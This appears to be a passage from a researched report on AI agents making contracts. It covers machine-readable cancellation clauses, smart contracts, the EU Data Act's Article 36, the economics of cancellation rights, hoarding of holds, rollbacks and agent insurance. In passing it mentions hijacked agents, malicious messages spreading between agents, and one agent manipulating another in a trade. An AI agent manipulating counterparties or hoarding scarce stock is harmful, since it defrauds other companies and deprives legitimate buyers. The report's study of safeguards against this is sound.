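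Suppose the server supplier's contract contains this clause:

> The buyer may cancel free of charge within 24 hours of ordering. After that, the buyer may cancel for a charge of 15 per cent. The buyer may not cancel after dispatch.

For the $15,000 order that the agent confirmed at 11:30 UTC on Tuesday 8 December, the clause might look like this as structured data:

```json
{
  "free_until": "2026-12-09T11:30:00Z",
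  "later_fee_percent": 15,
  "fee_applies_to": "price of cancelled items, without tax or delivery",
  "no_cancellation_after": "dispatch",
  "dispatch": "carrier's first scan of the parcel",
  "if_rules_conflict": "no_cancellation_after"
}
```

If the servers are still in the warehouse, a program can now work out that the buyer owes nothing for cancelling at 10:00 on Wednesday and $2,250 for cancelling at 15:00.

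Three of the six lines are not in the clause, and the last one matters most. Suppose the carrier scans the servers at 17:00 on Tuesday and the manager tries to cancel at 18:00. The buyer can cancel for free under the first sentence of the clause but cannot cancel under the third. A lawyer could argue for either reading, and the two companies might never need to decide between them. In a program, the answer has to be written in advance, and whoever wrote the last line chose the reading that favours the supplier.

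### Words that resist encoding

"Dispatch" could mean the moment the supplier prints the shipping label, the carrier collects the parcel, or the parcel leaves the carrier's depot. If the supplier's system marks an order as dispatched when it prints the label at 14:00, and the van comes at 17:00, the buyer loses three hours in which it could have cancelled. It is also unclear whether an order that ships in two parcels counts as dispatched while one of them is still in the warehouse.

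Even with a precise definition, the program cannot observe the warehouse, so it depends on someone to report the event. The supplier gains from reporting it early. A scan by the carrier is better evidence, since the carrier has less to gain.

Software would find it harder to apply a term that let the buyer cancel "on reasonable notice". The right length would depend on how quickly the supplier could resell the servers, what the two companies had done before and what is normal in the trade, and a court would decide this afterwards. The companies could replace the phrase with "three working days", which a program can apply, but that would change what they agreed. They could also automate only the clear cases. The software might accept a cancellation with five days' notice, refuse one with an hour's notice, and send anything in between to a person.

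A language model can read the original clause without any encoding and sensibly estimate what "reasonable" means. But the buyer's model produces only the buyer's reading, which may differ from the one the supplier's model produces. Models are probably more useful before the deal, when one could draft the structured version for both companies to check and sign. The companies would then find the gap over early dispatch before either had anything to lose from it.

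### Tools for linking text, data and code

In the 1990s, the programmer Ian Grigg devised the Ricardian contract, a signed text file that both people and programs can read, for a system that traded digital assets. Software calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and includes it in every transaction under the contract. If the supplier later shortened "24 hours" to "12 hours", its new file would not match the hash in the server order. The hash therefore proves which wording applied, as a snapshot of a shop's policies can in the Universal Commerce Protocol. The hash does not calculate a fee or settle what "dispatch" means.

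The Accord Project, an open-source effort to build contract templates, adds the calculation. Each template has three parts:

- The text of the clause, with blanks for values such as the 24 hours and the 15%.
- A data model, which specifies what can go in each blank, such as a length of time or a percentage.
- A program that takes a request, such as a cancellation at 15:00 on Wednesday, and returns the result, here a charge of $2,250.

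The text and the program use the same values for the blanks, so changing 15 to 20 changes both. Changes to the words around the blanks have to be made in the program separately. If a lawyer changes "after dispatch" to "after delivery" and nobody updates the program, it will keep refusing cancellations while the servers are in transit, even though the contract now allows them.

LegalRuleML, an OASIS standard, is a format for encoding the rules themselves. A drafter can use it to mark a rule as a permission, an obligation or a prohibition, record when it applies, and specify which rule takes priority if two conflict. The supplier could encode that the ban on cancelling after dispatch overrides the 24-hour free cancellation period. If a term is disputed, the drafter can also record two competing interpretations of it. But LegalRuleML only describes rules, and a separate program has to apply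 them.

A smart contract is a program that carries out all or part of an agreement, often on a blockchain. It could hold the buyer's $15,000 and, if the buyer cancelled on Wednesday afternoon, return $12,750 and send the supplier $2,250 without further approval from either of them. It would apply the fee rule as coded, even if the rule was badly written.

Businesses have used such tools mostly where the relevant facts already exist as data. From 2017 to 2019, the insurer AXA sold flight-delay cover that used a smart contract to trigger payment when flight records showed a long enough delay. AXA dropped it for lack of demand. In derivatives trading, some banks report to regulators using a shared, machine-readable model of trades and events from their trade association, ISDA. OpenBazaar, an online marketplace with no central operator, recorded its sales as Ricardian contracts until it closed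 in 2021. Also in 2021, the electronic signature company DocuSign bought Clause, a start-up behind much of the Accord Project. The purchase suggests commercial interest, but it doesn't show how many contracts use the project's templates.

Travel companies have exchanged cancellation deadlines and fees as ordinary data for years, and Booking.com does this with its partners. A simple fee schedule seems to need only a few agreed fields and someone with the power to define them, not a special contract language.

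### The same fields with different meanings

Agreeing on the fields is still not enough. In the coffee order from Reid and colleagues, both agents accept the same quantity and delivery date but interpret them differently.

Suppose the contract lets the buyer cancel for free until ten days before delivery and for 15% after that. With invented prices of $20 for a bag and $240 for a crate of 12 bags, the two companies would apply the same terms very differently:

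| | Buyer's reading | Supplier's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: 18 | 18 bags for $360 | 18 crates for $4,320 |
| Delivery: 03-07-2026 | 7 March | 3 July |
| Last day to cancel for free | 25 February | 23 June |
| Fee after that | $54 | $648 |

The buyer will probably discover the problem on 7 March, when no coffee arrives. It will think the delivery is late, while the supplier will think it is not due for months.

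A stated unit could still be ambiguous, because a "bag" of coffee can be 250 grams in a shop and 60 kilograms in the commodity trade. Reid and colleagues warn that the two organisations may understand even "deadline" and "authorised" differently, and that an attacker could exploit the difference. A dishonest supplier could also choose a definition of "dispatch" that buyers would not expect.

Besides shared definitions, Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace enforce a common message format and have its members test their agents together. They acknowledge that the format alone does not define what each field means. They also want the marketplace's rules to specify whose interpretation decides a dispute. Otherwise, each company can truthfully claim that its own agent handled the order correctly, and neither has a reason to concede.

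### The shared-records study

Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), both at IBM, ask in *From Conversations to Commitments* whether a shared, signed record of what agents agreed would help companies deal with each other. They built a system, Talea, that stores agents' messages as signed records on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky, and uses A2A to carry out tasks. They worked through an invented case in which an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption.

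One hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams each. The airline's agent proposes 560, and the hotel counters with 600. Each offer is a separate record with the price, the cancellation terms, the hotel's deadline for deciding, and a reference to the framework agreement between the companies. An acceptance must identify the version of the offer, so the airline can't accidentally accept the first price or rely on a check of terms that have since changed.

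Before accepting an offer, the airline's software calculates the most the booking could cost, including any cancellation charge. The maximum here is 120 × 600 = 72,000 dirhams, because the cancellation charge cannot exceed the price. If the software cannot calculate a maximum, or finds a term it cannot interpret, it does not accept the offer automatically.

This rule avoids some of the difficulty of encoding because the buyer's software needs only an upper limit on the charge, not the exact amount in every situation. The clause in the server contract would pass because it can never make the buyer owe more than the $15,000 price. A clause that made the buyer pay "the supplier's reasonable costs", with no cap, would go to a person.

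The software then sets aside the 72,000 dirhams, and the hotel either confirms the booking or closes the offer. Unlike an ordinary hold, this one doesn't lapse if the deadline passes without an answer, because the hotel may have confirmed in time but its message may be late. Keeping the money reserved stops the airline from spending it twice, but a hotel that never replies can tie up part of the budget indefinitely.

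The study's main finding is that confidentiality removes much of the reason for sharing a record. The airline needs two more hotels for the other 180 rooms, and it does not want any of the three to see the others' prices or its total budget of 200,000 dirhams. Each hotel can therefore see only its own exchange with the airline, which it could have kept as signed messages without a shared record. Any benefit is more likely to be inside the airline, for example when an auditor later asks why the hotels got different prices. Even there, Eberhardt and Habiba do not show that the shared record works better than well-kept separate records.

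A counter-offer can also leak information. If the airline proposes 560 dirhams because another hotel has offered 580, the first hotel can infer something about its competition from the number. A record published on the AT Protocol may already have reached other systems, so deleting the original does not take it back.

To test the rules, the researchers ran a small computer model of two deals in three configurations, which could reach 448, 448 and 576 states. None of these states involved overspending, double-booking or loss of funds for a confirmed booking. When the researchers changed the model to release the airline's money at the deadline, in some cases a confirmed booking was no longer funded.

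This is evidence that the rules are consistent, but not that companies would benefit from them. Only the messaging part of Talea runs, in a test environment with a single operator, and the spending and booking controls are still a design. Eberhardt and Habiba did not measure whether companies benefit, though they specify an experiment that could. They never work through a cancellation, so they do not test whether two companies' software would calculate the same fee.

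They do propose a good test for this. Two independently written programs would each work out what the parties owe in a set of sample cases, and their answers would have to match. For the server clause, the programs would probably agree about a cancellation after 30 hours with the servers still in the warehouse, but might well disagree about one after seven hours with the servers already on the road.

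### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU has required smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to stop them, under Article 36 of the Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023). According to the *smart contract* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, vendors must provide a safe way to end or interrupt transactions, protection against errors and manipulation, archiving, and strict access control. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the program must also be consistent with the agreement it carries out.

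Suppose a factory sells sensor readings to a maintenance company, and a smart contract releases a file every hour in return for a payment. If the contract starts releasing the wrong files, the stop function can prevent the next release. It does not reverse the earlier releases, because the maintenance company still has those files.

The function also does not give either company a right to end the contract on its own. Recital 104 in the Act's explanatory introduction, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, indicates that stopping the program implies the consent of both parties. The function would be little use if the factory had to ask for consent while wrong files were going out every hour, so the two companies should agree beforehand when either can use it alone.

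Article 36 would not cover the server order, which is for goods. It also exempts smart contracts that a company develops only for internal use.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It objected that no harmonised standards existed, terms such as "robustness" were undefined, the rules for checking compliance were unclear, and a stop function might be impossible on blockchains whose records nobody can change. The proposal would also remove vendors of smart contracts from the Act's scope, according to a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025).

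The objection about blockchains is only partly convincing, because a developer can write a pause function into a program even if nobody can edit the ledger's past entries. But someone then has to control the function, and people who choose a system without an operator want to avoid that. An attacker who stole the key to the function could also halt everyone's transactions.

The EU's institutions have not settled the matter:

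- The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, appear to favour deletion. Their draft position of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), repeats the Commission's reasons. They agreed on a final position on 21 October.
- In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), Brando Benifei, the member responsible, opposes deletion. Benifei accepts that the article is unclear but argues that removing it would leave automated data sharing without minimum safeguards. The opinion is only advice to the two committees in charge.
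- Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Negotiations with the Council would follow.

Article 36 therefore still applied in early December 2026. The part of the package that took effect in July postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act.

### When code and prose conflict

Suppose the supplier's contract sets a cancellation charge of 15%, but an employee types 1.5 into the structured version. The buyer's agent compares several suppliers' data and chooses this one partly because its cancellation charge looks low. When the manager cancels on Wednesday afternoon, the software charges $225, and the supplier demands the remaining $2,025 due under the contract.

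The best argument for following the data over the prose is that the buyer's agent relied on the data. If the prose always prevailed, a supplier could advertise free cancellation in the field that agents read and withdraw it in a paragraph deep in the contract. Every careful buyer would then need someone to read the full contract, and the structured terms would save no time. Following the data also gives both sides an immediate answer.

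On the other hand, the prose is usually what the people in charge read and approved, and it can deal with situations that the programmer did not anticipate. Errors in code can be very expensive. The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, told its investors that the code took priority over any description of it. In June 2016, someone used a flaw in the code to take ether worth tens of millions of dollars. Many people who had accepted the priority of code in principle abandoned it when they saw the losses, and most of the Ethereum network adopted a software change that let investors reclaim the money. A minority refused, and their version of the blockchain still exists.

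Neither text can override mandatory law. Under Recital 104, contract and consumer law still apply when a smart contract is used, so a shopper in France would keep the right to withdraw within 14 days even if the program had no function for it. In Talea's design, too, the framework agreement determines the legal effect of a booking, whatever the records contain.

For deals between companies, the most workable rule is probably to let the structured data prevail on the points it covers, such as the deadline and the fee, and let the prose govern everything else. The contract should state this rule. The supplier in the example would then lose $2,025, but it published both versions and could have compared them. The usual exception for mistakes should still apply if the buyer noticed the error or should have. A buyer might reasonably believe that the fee was 1.5%, but not that it would receive $15,000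 for cancelling.

The rule should be different when a person bought the goods after reading only the prose. That buyer never relied on the data, so the supplier should not be able to enforce a harsher term that appears only there.

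## Who pays for a right to cancel, and how can it be abused?

Two companies whose software calculates the same cancellation charge still have to agree on how high that charge should be. If it is zero, the seller has given the buyer an option, meaning the right but not the duty to cancel the order, and the seller must accept either choice.

Suppose a supplier sells ten servers for $20,000 and lets the buyer cancel free of charge for 48 hours. If the buyer cancels, the supplier has to find another customer quickly and gets 15% less, a loss of $3,000. The right to cancel therefore costs the supplier an average of $300 per order if the chance of cancellation is 10%, and $1,200 if it is 40%.

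The supplier can absorb this cost, raise its price or charge the buyers who cancel. If it raises its price, the increase has to be more than the average cost per buyer, because buyers who cancel get their money back and only the others pay the increase. The supplier would have to add $333 to the price at a 10% cancellation rate and $2,000 at 40%. A cancellation fee would be $3,000 at either rate.

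A single higher price also makes careful buyers pay for careless ones. If half the buyers cancel 10% of their orders and half cancel 40%, the supplier needs to add $1,000 to every order. The careful buyers may then move to a cheaper supplier that doesn't allow cancellation. The first supplier would be left with the careless buyers and would have to raise the increase from $1,000 to $2,000.

### How sellers pass on the cost

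Hotels charge for the right to cancel by selling the same room at a refundable and a non-refundable price. *Sticky price for declining risk?* (Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia, 2024) compares the two prices for the same room and night as check-in approaches, using about 25 million room postings from some 3,500 hotels in France, the UK, the US and Canada. The gap should narrow, because a guest who books two days ahead is unlikely to cancel, but it stayed at roughly 10% to 15% of the refundable price.

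The researchers found no evidence that hotels charged more for refundable rooms to recover the cost of unsold ones. The price difference persisted even at hotels that seemed unlikely to fill up, where a cancelled booking turns nobody else away. The researchers favour the explanation that some travellers overestimate their chance of cancelling. In their model, travellers who judged their risk correctly would pay about €18 extra for a refundable room if the risk was 8%, and about €4 if it was 2%. The average extra charge at French four-star hotels in the sample never fell below €25. A company whose agent records its past cancellations could work out when the refundable price is worth paying.

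Sellers can also earn back the cost through extra sales. Anderson, Hansen and Simester (2009), in *The Option Value of Returns*, fitted a model to purchase and return data from a mail-order clothing company. They estimated that customers valued the right to return women's shoes at more than $15 per purchase, about 30% of the average price, and that this right raised demand by more than half. For men's tops, the estimate was only $3 per purchase, and the company might have made more profit with stricter terms.

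A seller may get most of this benefit from a limited right. 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025) reports a 12% difference in occupancy between hotels that let guests cancel until one to three days before arrival and hotels with only non-refundable rates. Free cancellation up to arrival brought no further advantage. The hotels may have differed in other ways, so the policy may not explain the whole 12%.

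Some hotels also overbook, which moves part of the burden of cancellations to guests who did not cancel. If a hotel with 100 rooms accepts 110 bookings and 12% of the guests cancel, it needs about 97 rooms. If only 5% cancel, it needs 104 or 105, and some guests have to sleep elsewhere.

Between companies, a buyer that cancels may face delays. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) tracks 3,031 non-binding orders that a large chip manufacturer placed with 78 equipment suppliers. The manufacturer had a reason to order too much, since industry observers estimated that a one-hour delay in installing new capacity cost more than $100,000. It made only 53.2% of the orders firm.

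The suppliers responded by delivering later. Each extra percentage point in the manufacturer's recent cancellation rate was associated with a delay of about 1.6 days, and the effect was much stronger when demand exceeded supply. The manufacturer also cancelled more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. This is observational evidence about one powerful buyer, but it fits with *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, which examines one buyer and one supplier in the same industry. That supplier behaved as if a cancellation cost it about twice as much as a delay, so it was slow to start work.

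A supplier might offer free cancellation and then wait until the cancellation period ends before starting the order. An agent that chooses suppliers by price and cancellation fee would miss this delay.

### Rollbacks and careless users

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems for undoing agents' actions. They call these systems "rollbacks", but they use the word for any way of voiding or undoing an action, including the means of requesting it. They list three uses:

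- A user could undo what a faulty or hijacked agent did, such as a mistaken payment.
- The operator of a communication channel could withdraw a malicious message that was spreading from agent to agent.
- Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

The third use might persuade companies to make deals that they would otherwise consider too risky.

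Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist, because a merchant cannot easily predict demand if customers undo their orders at widely varying rates. Someone also has to review the requests. The researchers suggest that governments could step in if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, as the US did when it gave credit card holders a right to dispute charges. They also argue that rollbacks, even if few companies adopt them, help with malfunctioning agents. That is true of a company's own files, but the buyer in the server order would still need its supplier to take part.

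Chan and colleagues also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If users can easily undo an agent's mistakes, they have less reason to supervise it, and developers have less reason to build good controls. They suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium, a deductible (a fixed part of each loss) or a co-payment (a percentage of each loss).

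Whether this works depends on which of the three the user pays, and how much. Suppose that having a person review each $20,000 order takes $100 of staff time and cuts the chance of cancellation from 10% to 4%. Each cancellation costs $3,000, so the review prevents an average loss of $180 per order and is worth doing. But the buyer will weigh only its own share of that saving against the $100.

| What the buyer pays | Average saving from a review | Is the $100 review worth it to the buyer? |
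|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | No |
| A fixed premium of $300 per order | $0 | No |
| A $1,000 deductible per cancellation | $60 | No |
| A $2,000 deductible per cancellation | $120 | Yes |
| A 50% co-payment | $90 | No |
| An 80% co-payment | $144 | Yes |

A fixed premium raises money but doesn't encourage supervision. The buyer will pay for a review only if the deductible exceeds $1,667, which is more than half the loss. A deductible that large is much like an ordinary cancellation fee, and it leaves the buyer with less protection against honest mistakes.

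A premium that rises after each cancellation would also encourage care. It could put pressure on developers too, because customers would avoid agents that were expensive to insure. Chan and colleagues ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on a measure of the agent's reliability, which would have a similar effect. But a new agent has no record, and an update to an existing agent's underlying model could make its old record misleading.

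These remedies only partly answer the merchants' objection. Chan and colleagues do not say that the premiums and deductibles would go to the merchant. If the merchant did receive them, the supplier could recover its $3,000 but would still have to guess how many servers to build.

### Holding stock at many sellers

Chan and colleagues leave open how people might abuse rollbacks. An obvious weakness of free holds and cancellation windows is that a buyer can reserve far more than it needs.

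Suppose 20 suppliers each have 50 servers in stock and offer free 24-hour holds. A buyer that needs ten servers tells its agent to get the best deal. The agent holds ten servers at every supplier, 200 in all, and spends the day negotiating. It then buys ten and releases the other 190. If five buyers do this at the same time, they hold all 1,000 servers although they need only 50. A sixth buyer finds no servers available. Next time, its agent will probably place holds earlier and for longer.

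These buyers could all be honest. A person could do the same by phone, but calling 20 suppliers takes most of a day, and an agent can do it in seconds at almost no cost. Other buyers might abuse holds deliberately. A reseller could reserve scarce servers, advertise them at a higher price and confirm only those it sold. A competitor could renew its holds each time they lapsed, just to keep the servers from someone else.

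Hotel guests already do a milder version of this. An expert on Hospitality Net describes customers of online travel agencies who "book three hotels and decide later". Cancellation rates can be high where cancelling is easy. Hotel Speak reports that a study by the hotel technology company D-EDGE found an overall rate of almost 40% in 2018, compared with 18.2% for bookings made directly with hotels.

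Software also makes it easier to cancel when prices fall. In *Cancel, rebook, save*, Kmiecik and Antonio analysed about two million reservations at 628 Portuguese properties from 2022 to 2024. They looked for guests who cancelled a booking and made a cheaper one for the same stay within a minute, a pattern that suggests automation. Several companies offer automatic rebooking as a service, and some travel agents keep the savings.

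Such rebookings made up 0.94% of all reservations, and the share rose from 0.67% in 2022 to 1.09% in 2024. The hotels received 16.2% less on average for each one, and about €1.24 million less in total. The one-minute limit probably missed many cases, so these figures are low estimates. The study did not cover AI agents, and rebooking a room is less harmful than hoarding rooms, because the hotel still has a guest.

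But rebooking undermines the calculation at the start of this section, which treated the 10% chance of cancellation and the 15% resale loss as independent. If the market price of the servers drops from $20,000 to $17,000 during the window, every buyer with an agent that tracks prices has a reason to cancel, and the supplier can resell only at the lower price. Overbooking also becomes riskier, because it relies on a fairly steady cancellation rate. Thousands of agents watching the same prices might all cancel in one hour and almost none in the next.

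### Deposits, caps and fees

A marketplace could discourage hoarding in several ways. The table compares two buyers that each buy ten servers at $2,000 apiece, one after holding only those ten and the other after holding 200. The rates are invented.

| Limit | Holds 10, buys 10 | Holds 200, buys 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit of 10% | $2,000 tied up for a day | $40,000 tied up for a day |
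| Fee of 0.25% on everything held | $50 | $1,000 |
| Fee of 1% on whatever is released | $0 | $3,800 |
| Cap of 30 servers across all suppliers | No effect | The marketplace refuses 170 of the holds |

A refundable deposit is a weak deterrent because tying up $40,000 for a day costs only about $9 at 8% annual interest. It stops only buyers that are short of cash. The fee on released servers targets hoarding most directly, but it also penalises a buyer that holds ten servers at each of two suppliers to compare them. To reduce that penalty, the marketplace could let each buyer release a certain number of servers for free.

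Hotels already use some of these limits. Hoteliers quoted by Bookassist, a company that sells booking software, ask for deposits, check guests' cards a week in advance, refuse refunds for stays of five nights or more, and set stricter terms for early bookings. On the North American Booking.com pages that Lacetera and colleagues examined, the maximum number of rooms of one type that a customer could select at once was nearly always ten or fewer, though this does not stop a customer from making a second booking.

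A cap on each buyer's holds also fails if one buyer can pose as several. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a legally identifiable person or company without necessarily making the name public. A marketplace could use this to count a company's holds together across all its agents. It would still be hard to detect a company that places holds through subsidiaries or hired intermediaries.

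Sellers sometimes ban customers who return too much. Anderson and colleagues mention two sisters whom the Filene's Basement department stores banned from all 21 branches in 2003 for this reason. Automated bans would need an appeal process, because a faulty agent could get a company banned by every supplier in a marketplace overnight.

Stock exchanges have the most experience with software that places and cancels orders in bulk. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) allows member states to let exchanges charge more for a cancelled order than for an executed one. Exchanges can also vary the fee according to how long the order was open. *Article L420-6 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, as reproduced by French Business Law, also lets exchanges charge more to members that cancel a high proportion of their orders.

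The Oslo exchange announced an early fee for cancelling orders, according to Flanagan (2012), *Exchange Fee Structure May Save HFT From Regulatory Claws*. It applied to members that placed more than 70 orders for each completed trade, and the count mainly covered orders that the member cancelled or changed within a second.

A server marketplace could copy the ratio but should reverse the timing, so that the fee rises the longer a hold lasts. An exchange has reason to discourage orders that are cancelled before anyone can trade with them, but a server supplier loses almost nothing from a one-second hold and much more from one that lasts all day.

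### The Agentic Risk Standard

Fees and cancellation windows do not help when nobody can reverse the action. If an agent loses a user's money on a currency trade, the bank on the other side will not give it back. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), under which the trade stands and the user receives compensation, in the legal sense, for the loss.

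If a job puts only the user's fee at risk, such as making a slide deck, ARS keeps the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If the agent needs the user's money to do the job, escrow for the fee is not enough, and the user can buy cover from an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk for a premium.

In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. It might go like this:

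1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task, the deadline and what counts as failure. The user puts the $2 fee in escrow.
2. The underwriter asks the user for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral, which is money the provider can lose if the job fails.
3. If both pay, the agent receives the $10. If either refuses, the job goes ahead only if a person signs to accept the whole risk.
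4. The agent submits a receipt from the bank, and the evaluator checks it against the agreement.
5. If the agent has lost all the money in a way the policy covers, the user gets back the $10 and the fee. The provider's collateral covers $1, and the underwriter pays $9.

The size of the premium determines how many users buy cover. If *M* is the money at risk, *D* the collateral, *p* the estimated chance of failure and *λ* the underwriter's markup for costs and profit, the premium is:

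*p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

For a $10,000 job with $4,000 of collateral and a 15% chance of failure, the premium is $900 without a markup and $1,800 with a 100% markup. A user who expects to lose $1,500 on average without cover would pay $900 but not $1,800.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. As they raised the markup from zero to 100%, the share of jobs with cover fell from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, users' losses were 61% lower at zero markup but only 24% lower at 100%. There were also 12% to 23% fewer failures, depending on the markup, because jobs did not go ahead when providers refused to post collateral. Most of those jobs would probably have succeeded, and the drop in failures does not account for that lost work.

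The underwriter lost 1,412 when it charged no markup, and made a profit at every markup from 10% upwards. Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a markup to survive. A real underwriter certainly would need one, but the simulation is weak evidence for this. With perfect risk estimates and no markup, the premium equals the expected payout, so the loss came from chance in a single run.

Bad risk estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter recognised none of the risk, cover became so cheap that users bought it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost 67,483. A popular insurance scheme for agents could therefore be close to collapse. Hua and colleagues consider risk estimation the main bottleneck. Chandler Fang, a co-author and the founder of T54, the start-up that publishes the standard's code, told Fortune that more detailed models should follow (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do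 when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

The measured reductions in users' losses overstate the benefit because they leave out premiums. If estimates are accurate and there is no markup, insured users as a group pay, on average, as much in premiums as the underwriter pays out to them. What they gain is protection from a large sudden loss, plus any collateral they receive.

ARS would suit merchants better than a right to cancel, because the sale stands and the buyer's side pays for the mistake. But it might not have helped the buyer in the server order. If the signed agreement had set a limit of $20,000, an agent that spent $15,000 would have complied. The manager's later correction would count only if someone had added it to the agreement. A leak of a customer list would be even harder to insure against because, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed way to price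 harm to privacy.

The simulation also does not test moral hazard, because each agent fails equally often with or without cover. Collateral gives the provider a reason to take care, but the insured user in the simulation gets back everything the agent loses and so has little reason to watch it. A deductible like the one Chan and colleagues suggest could give the user more reason to do so, but Hua and colleagues did not include one.
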